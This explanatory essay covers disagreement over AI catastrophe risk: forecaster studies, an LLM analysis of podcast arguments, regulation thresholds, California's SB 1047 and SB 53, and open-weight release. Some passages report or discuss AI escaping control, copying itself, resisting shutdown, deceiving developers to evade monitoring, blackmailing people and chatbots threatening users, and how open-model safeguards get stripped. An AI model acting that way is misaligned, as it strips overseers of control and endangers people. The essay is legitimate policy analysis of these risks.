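The participants found nothing like this. Their best crux was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 bears on this question but does not settle it, because an evaluator would have to conclude that the models have all three abilities.

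To measure how much a crux would narrow the disagreement, the study calculated the effect for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant and reported the pair in the middle. For this question they were Blake and Yael, both aliases:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Probability that evaluators reach the finding | 15.0% | 31.5% |
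| Probability of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Probability of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are 22.7 points apart. They would be about 30.3 points apart if the finding emerged and 19.2 points apart if it did not. Averaging these gaps requires a single probability for the finding, which the study calculates as 22.17 percent by taking the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds. Weighting the gaps by that probability gives an average of about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. The study reports 21.48 points, or 5.35 percent less disagreement. The difference seems to arise because the study measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts for more than a move from 15 to 18 percent, and then applies the resulting percentage to the original gap.

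On either measure, the narrowing comes almost entirely from Yael, because Blake barely moves whatever happens. With Yael's own 31.5 percent forecast of the finding, the expected gap would not shrink at all. It shrinks only because the combined forecast is lower, which gives more weight to the case in which nothing alarming is found and Yael becomes less worried. The same pattern held for the groups as a whole. The median sceptic would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent after such a finding, but gave the finding only a 1 percent chance. Sceptics this confident cannot expect to move far, since someone at 0.1 percent would contradict themselves by giving more than a 10 percent chance to ending up above 1 percent.

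Many popular subjects of argument were even weaker cruxes. The median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast at all if US economic growth averaged 4 percent a year to 2030, if the US government required testing of AI systems before release, or if AI became a much higher priority for one party than for the other. The groups' forecasts did not overlap on a longer-range question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. The concerned median was 43 percent and the sceptical median 2 percent. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, often because it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and four saw no connection.

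Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what its developers intend, halved their own estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent, while the median sceptic's would not move. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The sceptics would pay more attention if superforecasters as a group became worried. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mostly deference to peers. More likely, participants assumed that people whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only because of new evidence. Learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would be expected to widen the typical disagreement by about 10 percent, because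 both sides thought such a change of mind unlikely and the concerned participants would grow more worried without it.

These estimates are rough. Few people have studied whether anyone is good at conditional forecasts like these, and most evidence about forecasting skill covers events less than two years away. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant expected to raise their estimate to 37 percent if AI caused two deadly disasters of increasing size by 2030. After about an hour's thought, the median answer was 17 percent, lower than the group's starting estimate. Participants may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. The concerned group mostly expected new policies to make little difference, but several members later lowered their forecasts because of news about policy.

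### How an AI would come to kill people

If forecasts for the next few years explain little of the disagreement, most of it must concern later events. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. They disagreed about what goals such an AI would have and whether it could act on them.

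Concerned participants argued, as in the paperclip maximiser thought experiment, that an AI with almost any ambitious goal might kill people for their resources or to avoid being switched off. They doubted that training would prevent this, because a model that behaves well in training may pursue other goals once conditions change.

The sceptics agreed that dangerous goals were possible but saw no reason to think them especially likely. They argued that few of the goals an AI might have require killing everyone. A machine indifferent to people might leave them alone, much as people have never tried to kill every cockroach. Violence and deception have drawbacks, so a clever machine might find easier ways to achieve its goals. And since developers train AI on human writing, it may pick up human values.

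The groups also disagreed about whether an AI could threaten humanity without great advances in robotics. Several sceptics thought it could not, and expected robotics to lag far behind AI. Concerned participants replied that an AI could get people to act for it through payment, deception or blackmail, or do much of the damage through computers alone.

The two groups disagreed much more about some outcomes than others. The median concerned participant gave a 12 percent chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, against 0.02 percent for the median sceptic. For extinction through people misusing AI, the medians were much closer, at 0.5 percent and 0.03 percent. The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about one outcome, a severe fall in human well-being through misuse, to which they gave 4 percent and the concerned group 2 percent. The gap was still wide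 for outcomes that could leave survivors. The concerned group's median forecast that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years was 32 percent, and the sceptics' was 1 percent.

### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the project also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period. They included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median forecasts that AI would cause at least one of these within a thousand years were 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. But the groups expected the danger at different times:

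| Period | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 30 percent because medians of separate answers need not sum to the median of the total.)

The wider set of outcomes and the longer period both contribute to the agreement. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by 2100, it was less than five times as high, but the gap grew from 20 to 27 percentage points. The gap fell to 10 points only when the period was extended to a thousand years. So the sceptics believe that AI could do terrible harm, but they expect most of it after 2100 and doubt that it would wipe out humanity.

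The concerned group's median forecast was that AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the eleven answered "never". The four-century gap was odd because both groups expect very capable AI by 2100, so the institute interviewed three sceptics about it. They thought that even an AI able to do 95 percent of mental work would leave a long tail of important tasks to people, as driverless cars had done. They also expected physical skills to take longer than mental ones, and thought society might decide against using powerful AI widely or find it too expensive. The question itself may have inflated the gap. The reader who objected to the focus on extinction also asked whether "displaced" would cover people who follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well, and some participants did not regard displacement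 as bad.

### Slow change or a new species

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups based their forecasts on different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, new technology takes a long time to spread, and people respond to dangers as they appear. The concerned group began from the observation that large mammals died out on most continents when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

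*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from identical assumptions and each knows what the others have concluded and that they are rational. Real people are not perfectly rational and cannot be sure how honest or careful others are, so the theorem does not prove that different starting assumptions caused this dispute. But it does make them an obvious possible cause to examine when informed people still disagree after weeks of discussion.

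People who start with different estimates of the risk can still disagree after interpreting new evidence in the same way. Suppose two people learn something that is ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. Each should multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten. A person who started at 0.1 percent would move to about 1 percent, and a person who started at 25 percent would move to about 77 percent.

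The participants also interpreted evidence differently. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate tenfold after the finding about self-copying models, while the median concerned participant would have stayed at 25 percent. Some concerned participants expected it to make them more worried, and others less, because evaluators would have caught the problem in time.

The groups also gave different weight to theory. Concerned participants were willing to rely on an argument with several logical steps if each step seemed sound. The sceptics had seen too many plausible theories fail in practice, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast to 2 percent, and the median sceptic would not change theirs.

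The study could not establish why people differ in this way, though Rosenberg and colleagues suggest training, personality and social incentives as possible causes. But evidence can sometimes change starting assumptions. One of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared.

### Where podcast guests part ways

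The adversarial collaboration took months and involved 22 people. The study by Koçak and colleagues maps the same dispute without recruiting participants, using what podcast guests said between April 2018 and March 2026. At each step two language models worked independently, and a third compared their output with the source and made the final decision.

The models first summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI. They then broke each summary into conclusions and their supporting premises, including unstated ones. They labelled each premise as a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. On existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, and the models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82 percent of these 9,182 pairs, one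 person could not consistently hold both.

For each conflicting pair, the models looked for the premises that contradicted each other and asked which contradictions were roots. A root disagreement does not depend on any other, while a derivative one would disappear if the two speakers settled its root. Between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy the models found seven contradictions, of which three were roots:

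- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast);
- whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat ones that go wrong and so make a failure recoverable (cause and effect);
- whether the historical pattern, in which people found countermeasures to each new technology, applies to a danger that allows no second attempt (a fact).

The other four disagreements all derived from the first. One was over whether the better analogy was Yampolskiy's perpetual motion machine or LeCun's jet engine, which engineers made safe by refining it over decades. According to this analysis, the two men would stop arguing about the analogies if they agreed on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive.

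The mix of root disagreements means little without a comparison. If guests talk mostly about current facts, many of their disagreements could be about facts simply for that reason. So Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of root disagreements with its share of all the premises in the same arguments:

| Type | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises | Difference in points (95% interval) |
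|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (+6.4 to +16.9) |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (+11.1 to +19.0) |
| Present or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Guests argued from facts more than from anything else, but they mostly accepted each other's facts. Forecasts made up only about a tenth of what they said but about a quarter of their disagreements.

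Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by their account of how AI would or would not cause a catastrophe. The most common pessimistic account, given by twelve speakers, was that a superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans. Ten speakers on the optimistic side saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued that AI will lack the drives that make animals dangerous, because people design AI whereas animals evolved. The superforecasters and safety researchers had likewise argued about when such AI would arrive and what goals it would have.

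Both studies therefore suggest that people disagree about forecasts and about how AI would cause harm, but they are weaker evidence that values play little part. The adversarial collaboration asked for probabilities, so participants had little occasion to disagree about what is right or worth risking. The podcast study analysed the reasons guests gave in public, which may not be the ones that convinced them. A person's moral feelings about risking human lives could influence which forecasts they find believable, and neither method would detect this.

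The podcast results also depend on the accuracy of the language models. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. This suggests that the models extracted arguments reliably, but language models also wrote the summaries, and the students did not check the later sorting of disagreements into types and roots. For those steps, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models' outputs matched, which would not reveal errors the models shared.

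Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their categories also do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as a good reason to believe something. The adversarial collaboration found this distinction important. Marc Andreessen, for example, told Fridman that arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions and amount to religious speculation. This is mainly a complaint about the quality of the evidence, and someone could share it without having a firm forecast.

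## How much evidence is needed before regulating

To decide whether a rule is justified, a person needs a view on how likely an AI catastrophe is, how bad it would be, how much the rule would help and what its drawbacks would be. So someone who gives catastrophe a 1 percent chance may still want strict rules, and someone who gives it 20 percent may oppose a particular bill because they think it would not work.

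### A simple threshold

Cost-benefit analysis combines these judgements. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that the rule would remove, and *C* the cost of the rule, including any benefits of AI that people would lose or get later. The rule prevents an expected loss of *p* × *L* × *r*, so it is worth having if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *L* × *r* gives the lowest probability at which the rule pays:

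*p* > *C* / (*L* × *r*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule would remove 10 percent of the risk and that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as the rule. The rule is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above *C* / (1,000*C* × 0.1), or 1 percent. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the median final forecast was 20 percent among concerned participants and 0.12 percent among sceptics, so the median concerned participant should support this rule and the median sceptic should oppose it. If a catastrophe would cost 10,000 times as much as the rule, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent, and both should support the rule despite their different forecasts.

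People can also agree on *p* and disagree about the rule. Suppose three people all put the risk at 5 percent and the loss at 1,000 units:

| View of the rule | *r* | *C* | Expected loss prevented | Supports it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works and costs little | 10% | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Developers would get around it | 1% | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| It would delay valuable medicines | 10% | 10 | 5 | No |

If a rule would make catastrophe more likely, *r* is negative, and the more worried someone is, the more strongly they should oppose it. Narayanan and Kapoor think most attempts to limit who can have powerful models would raise the risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that such limits would leave society dependent on a few companies and unprepared when the technology spread anyway. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum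 LessWrong, rejects their picture of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that, because AI is so powerful, the West would be taking too great a risk if it slowed its defences while adversaries improved their attacks.

### Waiting for more evidence

The formula treats regulation as a single decision, but a legislature can also wait. Suppose again that a rule costs 1 unit and would remove 10 percent of the risk of losing 1,000 units, and that *p* is 2 percent. Acting now prevents an expected loss of 2 units, for a net gain of 1. But suppose there is a one in five chance that the risk is 10 percent, that it is otherwise zero, and that research will show which within a year. A legislature that waits will pass the rule only if the risk is 10 percent, for a net gain of 10 − 1 = 9 units. The expected gain from waiting is 1.8 units, so waiting is better.

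This assumes that nothing irreversible happens during the year. If delay halves the rule's benefit, perhaps because developers have published weights that nobody can recall, waiting is worth only 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8 units, and acting now is better. If the legislature could act now and repeal the rule after good news, having incurred only a tenth of the cost, acting would be worth about 1.7 units. That is nearly the value of waiting when delay is harmless, and about twice the value of waiting when delay halves the benefit.

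Waiting for more evidence makes more sense if a rule would be hard to repeal, and less sense if the harm could not be undone. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about rules that are hard to repeal. In a 2026 follow-up for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that powers created to restrict AI could permanently expand government control over what people build, publish and research. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for keeping regulatory options open, accepts that experts are deeply uncertain about AI but points out that delay also has risks.

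Some objections don't fit the formula. The size of *L* depends on moral questions, such as whether to count people who would never be born. If someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, any rule that makes it even slightly less likely passes the test, whatever the rule costs. The formula also leaves out who pays and whether the state has the right to impose the rule.

### The burden of proof

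Narayanan and Kapoor do not think policymakers should run this calculation. They regard the probabilities as personal judgements without a sound basis, because forecasters have neither past cases nor a precise model to work from. They add that policymakers can't reliably estimate the costs and benefits either, or even be sure whether some policies would raise or lower the risk.

They also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop a model limits freedom, while paying for better defences does not, so the licence needs a stronger justification.

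They forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy and will remain under human control. They accept rules on consequential uses of AI, and cite the circuit breakers that regulators introduced for trading after automated trades contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010. They recommend guarding against catastrophes through resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from any source. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, and governments could help hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their software. These defences would work whether or not an attacker had used AI.

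Kapoor and Narayanan would accept some restrictions without proof of harm, but they want a higher standard for rules that apply before harm has occurred, that burden developers instead of the people who misuse their products, or that bypass normal lawmaking. They cite US encryption policy as a warning. The government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

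People who want earlier action reply that a good safety record can be misleading. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. That record helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. Some supporters of early rules also doubt that governments can rely on rules about how AI is used. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once a company has developed a dangerous system unsafely, nobody can enforce limits on what users, or the system itself, will do. An article on the legal site Lawfare proposes regulating both AI systems and their use, as in aviation, where regulators approve the aeroplane and also decide who may fly it.

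The argument from legitimacy is less one-sided than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, because a government that leaves a dangerous technology unrestricted also exposes people to a risk they could reasonably reject. They acknowledge that spreading powerful models widely could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course, but this works only if the warning signs appear before the harm does. Resilience, however, is useful under almost any forecast, and much of what they recommend, including transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, appeals to people who are far more worried than they are.

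### The exchange over "evidence-based AI policy"

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, including Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers use them to justify highly committal policies. They also asked for more research on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that already posed by existing tools and information. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further, arguing that governments should not depart from existing regulation until they understand the marginal risks.

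Casper and colleagues replied that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies control much of the information and have reasons to withhold it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A government that waits for data will also tend to neglect harms that are harder to measure. Casper and colleagues compared some calls for more evidence to the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco and climate change. They also complained that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

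Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do (for example, by forbidding certain uses of a model), from process regulation, which governs how they work (for example, by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents). They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing information. They list fifteen process measures. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a national AI safety institute.

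Casper and colleagues anticipate two objections. The first is that paperwork would burden developers, and they answer that leading companies have already promised to do much of it. The second is that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

Bommasani's later work moved in the same direction. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three academic leaders for a report on regulating frontier models. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), rejects the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. It also accepts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons, and points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict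 that it would do great damage. It too discusses tobacco and oil companies that hid what they knew, but stresses that AI companies may have different motives. The report recommends transparency rules, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

By mid-2025, the two sides largely agreed on rules that generate evidence. Bommasani and colleagues still wanted policymakers to focus on marginal risk and took no position on any particular bill. The exchange did not settle how much evidence would justify forbidding a company to release a model, the most contentious question in California.

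### SB 1047

*Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by state senator Scott Wiener, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and to some costly modified versions. It targeted "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it already contained a test of marginal risk.

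Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a detailed safety plan. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it commercially. The bill would also have required annual outside audits, given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, and created a state board to oversee the rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

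Opponents gave several different reasons:

- Google and Meta both sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI. OpenAI wanted federal regulation instead, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) accepted that government had a role in reducing AI's risks, but called the bill premature and thought it would duplicate federal work.
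- Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. After legislators softened the bill, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still found substantial problems with its basic design.
- Some academics thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this was often the main motive of scholars who opposed the bill, because its justification persuaded only people who already shared its premises.

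Only some of these objections depend on a low estimate of the risk. Anthropic took catastrophic risk seriously but initially declined to support the bill, while calling its aims worthy and proposing amendments. Legislators adopted many of them, and Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain. The amendments could explain the company's shift in those weeks without any change in its general concern about AI.

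Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote as an example of the demand for evidence, he insisted on rules based on "empirical evidence and science". But he also agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that it could miss a small, specialised model that was just as dangerous, while imposing strict standards on a large model that performed only basic tasks. He wanted the law to consider whether people were using a system in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

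### SB 53

Wiener returned with a narrower bill, based on the recommendations of Bommasani and colleagues. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the law took effect in January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls it "a very light-touch approach". It differs from SB 1047 mainly in what developers must do:

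| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Must be public, and the company must follow it, but the law sets no standard |
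| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a public report on the model |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for later violations | $1 million |

SB 53 still selects models by the computing power used to train them, which was Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047. The threshold seems to have mattered less once crossing it mostly meant publishing documents. Casper and colleagues had argued in general terms that a process rule applied to the wrong company creates some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a substantive rule can keep a useful product off the market. SB 1047's ban on risky releases and the strict standards that came with it were therefore probably what divided people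 who took the risk seriously.

Under the threshold formula, a weaker law can win wider support. In the earlier illustration, a law that removed 10 percent of the risk was worth its cost once the probability reached 1 percent. Suppose a weaker law removes only 2 percent of the risk but costs a twentieth as much. Its threshold is 0.05 / (1,000 × 0.02), or 0.25 percent, so people with much lower probability estimates can support it.

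Bommasani and colleagues report that evidence of danger had also grown since the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and companies' own evaluations suggested that their models might soon help novices make biological weapons. It is hard to know how much this evidence influenced Newsom, who has never had to state a probability of catastrophe to sign or veto a bill.

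Kapoor and Narayanan list auditing among the measures that people on both sides of the argument about AI's dangers support. Yet legislators satisfied opponents of SB 53 by removing a requirement that would have made audits compulsory from 2030. Anthropic backed the bill, as did labour and AI safety groups, while several business associations opposed it or wanted further changes. Commercial interests may explain that opposition better than forecasts of AI's dangers do.

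Legislators also narrowed the incidents that companies must report. SB 1047 would have made companies report a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, though a company must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An escape like that of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could therefore go unreported if it injured no one and involved no such deception. From January 2027 the state's emergency office must send legislators an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the summary may leave out some near misses that could warn them of more serious incidents.

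## Why the same facts lead to opposite views on open-weight release

SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases, while SB 53 forbids none. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot withdraw them after discovering a danger. Supporters and opponents of open release agree on this and many other facts, so they mostly disagree about what will happen next and how much each consideration should count.

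### The case against release

Both sides accept that published weights cannot be recalled. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint company letter defending open models, concedes that weights leave the developer's control on release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The two sides disagree about how much this matters. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns. Someone who fears misuse will be glad that a dangerous model can be withdrawn, while a business that had built its software on one of those models would have reason to prefer weights that nobody can take away.

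People can also remove an open model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with further training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current defences usually fail against deliberate modification, and that well-meaning users can weaken them by accident. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

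Researchers can only forecast whether safeguards will stay this fragile. One promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, because users can't reactivate a skill the model never learned. But a user could still give the model the missing information, and researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. Supporters of openness point out that people also get around the safeguards on closed models, but the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for every user at once, while users of an open model have to choose to install the fix.

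Opponents also argue that nobody can monitor how people use an open model. This is true, because the developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers or close an abuser's account. The dispute is over how much protection monitoring provides. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of closed American models, so monitoring can miss large-scale abuse. The same report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches show that the danger is real, but not how much open release contributed to it, because the attacker might have succeeded with something else.

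### The case for release

Open weights let outsiders study a model's internal workings, which some safety research requires. But weights alone reveal little about how a developer made the model. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found that none of the 16 notable open releases it counted came with full information about the training data.

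The claim that scrutiny by many people makes AI safer overall is a forecast. The letter's signatories suggest openness may be one of the most important paths to safety. In a July post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei agreed with much of the letter but thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. A developer can also give selected researchers full access without publishing anything, so scrutiny is a reason to publish only if a larger group would find problems those researchers would miss.

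The forecasts differ most over defence. The signatories argue that people who defend computer systems need models as capable as those attackers use. They never mention biology, Amodei's main example for the opposing view. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

Even in cybersecurity, giving attackers and defenders the same model may not help them equally. When a software company publishes the code for a security fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw, and users remain exposed until they receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's findings, reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A defender could use the same model to find flaws first, but would still have to get a fix to millions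 of users.

The lower cost of open-weight models is mostly a matter of fact. On one test of computer work that Mozilla cites, GLM-5.2 scored about four points below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at less than a fifth of the cost. People disagree about whether the lower cost will last. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that the Chinese state helps developers sustain heavy losses, and that these developers have already begun to tighten licence terms for some large customers.

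The committee also worries about dependence, which supporters of open weights want to reduce. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it without any supplier's permission, but it can still fall behind if nobody publishes a better one. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. The committee compares Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

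People disagree about concentration of power largely because they weigh its dangers differently. The letter's signatories fear that a few companies will control advanced AI. Amodei is more afraid that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful model and use it for conquest or repression, and he points out that such a government need never publish it. Hardware also limits how widely open weights can spread power. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model at the centre of the 2026 dispute, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up to run it requires at least 64 specialised chips. Some people would defend the freedom to run and modify software regardless of these comparisons, because they treat it as a principle rather than one benefit among several.

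### What a release adds

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made marginal risk central to the debate over open weights in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that studies showing an open model can help with something harmful should also compare it with search engines and closed models, which might help just as much. They found that most studies at the time had not made this comparison. Two years later, Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still omit the comparison.

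The answer depends on the baseline, meaning the situation with which someone compares the release. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers who had only older tools would succeed in 10 serious cyberattacks a year. They would succeed in 14 once they could also use the closed models on sale, in 18 with the open models already in circulation as well, and in 20 after a new open release:

| Baseline | Attacks a year | Attacks added by comparison |
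|---|---|---|
| Older tools only | 10 | 10 |
| Closed models as well | 14 | 6 |
| Existing open models as well | 18 | 2 |

All three comparisons are correct, but each suits a different question. A company deciding whether to publish one model should use the last row, because the older open models will remain available whatever it does. Someone asking whether open release has been a good idea in general should compare a world with open models to one without them. On these figures, that means comparing 20 attacks with 14.

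The benefit of withholding a model also depends on how soon a rival would release a similar one. Suppose a model would add two attacks a year. If a rival is certain to publish an equally capable model in three months, withholding the first prevents only half an attack. If the rival would take a year, withholding it prevents two. But every developer can reason this way about the others. Five releases could each add two attacks and seem almost harmless compared with the one before, but together they would add ten. Tse and colleagues warn about this accumulation and want developers to review the total periodically.

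The baseline also depends on whom a rule would cover. An American law that stopped American companies from publishing weights would leave Chinese models available, so it would prevent only the harm that American models add beyond what Chinese models already make possible. An international agreement could prevent more. This is one reason two people can accept the same test results but disagree about a national ban.

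### Three months behind, or seven

The best open models trail the best closed ones, and the length of the lag affects both the risk and the case for restrictions. The researcher Sebastian Raschka estimates the lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score on a fixed index of benchmarks. According to a Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the leading open model on December 3, 2026, was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model.

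Open models' lag on this measure has risen and fallen since 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and most likely six. He also observed that more progress now happens each month than before, so the same lag can mean a wider gap in ability.

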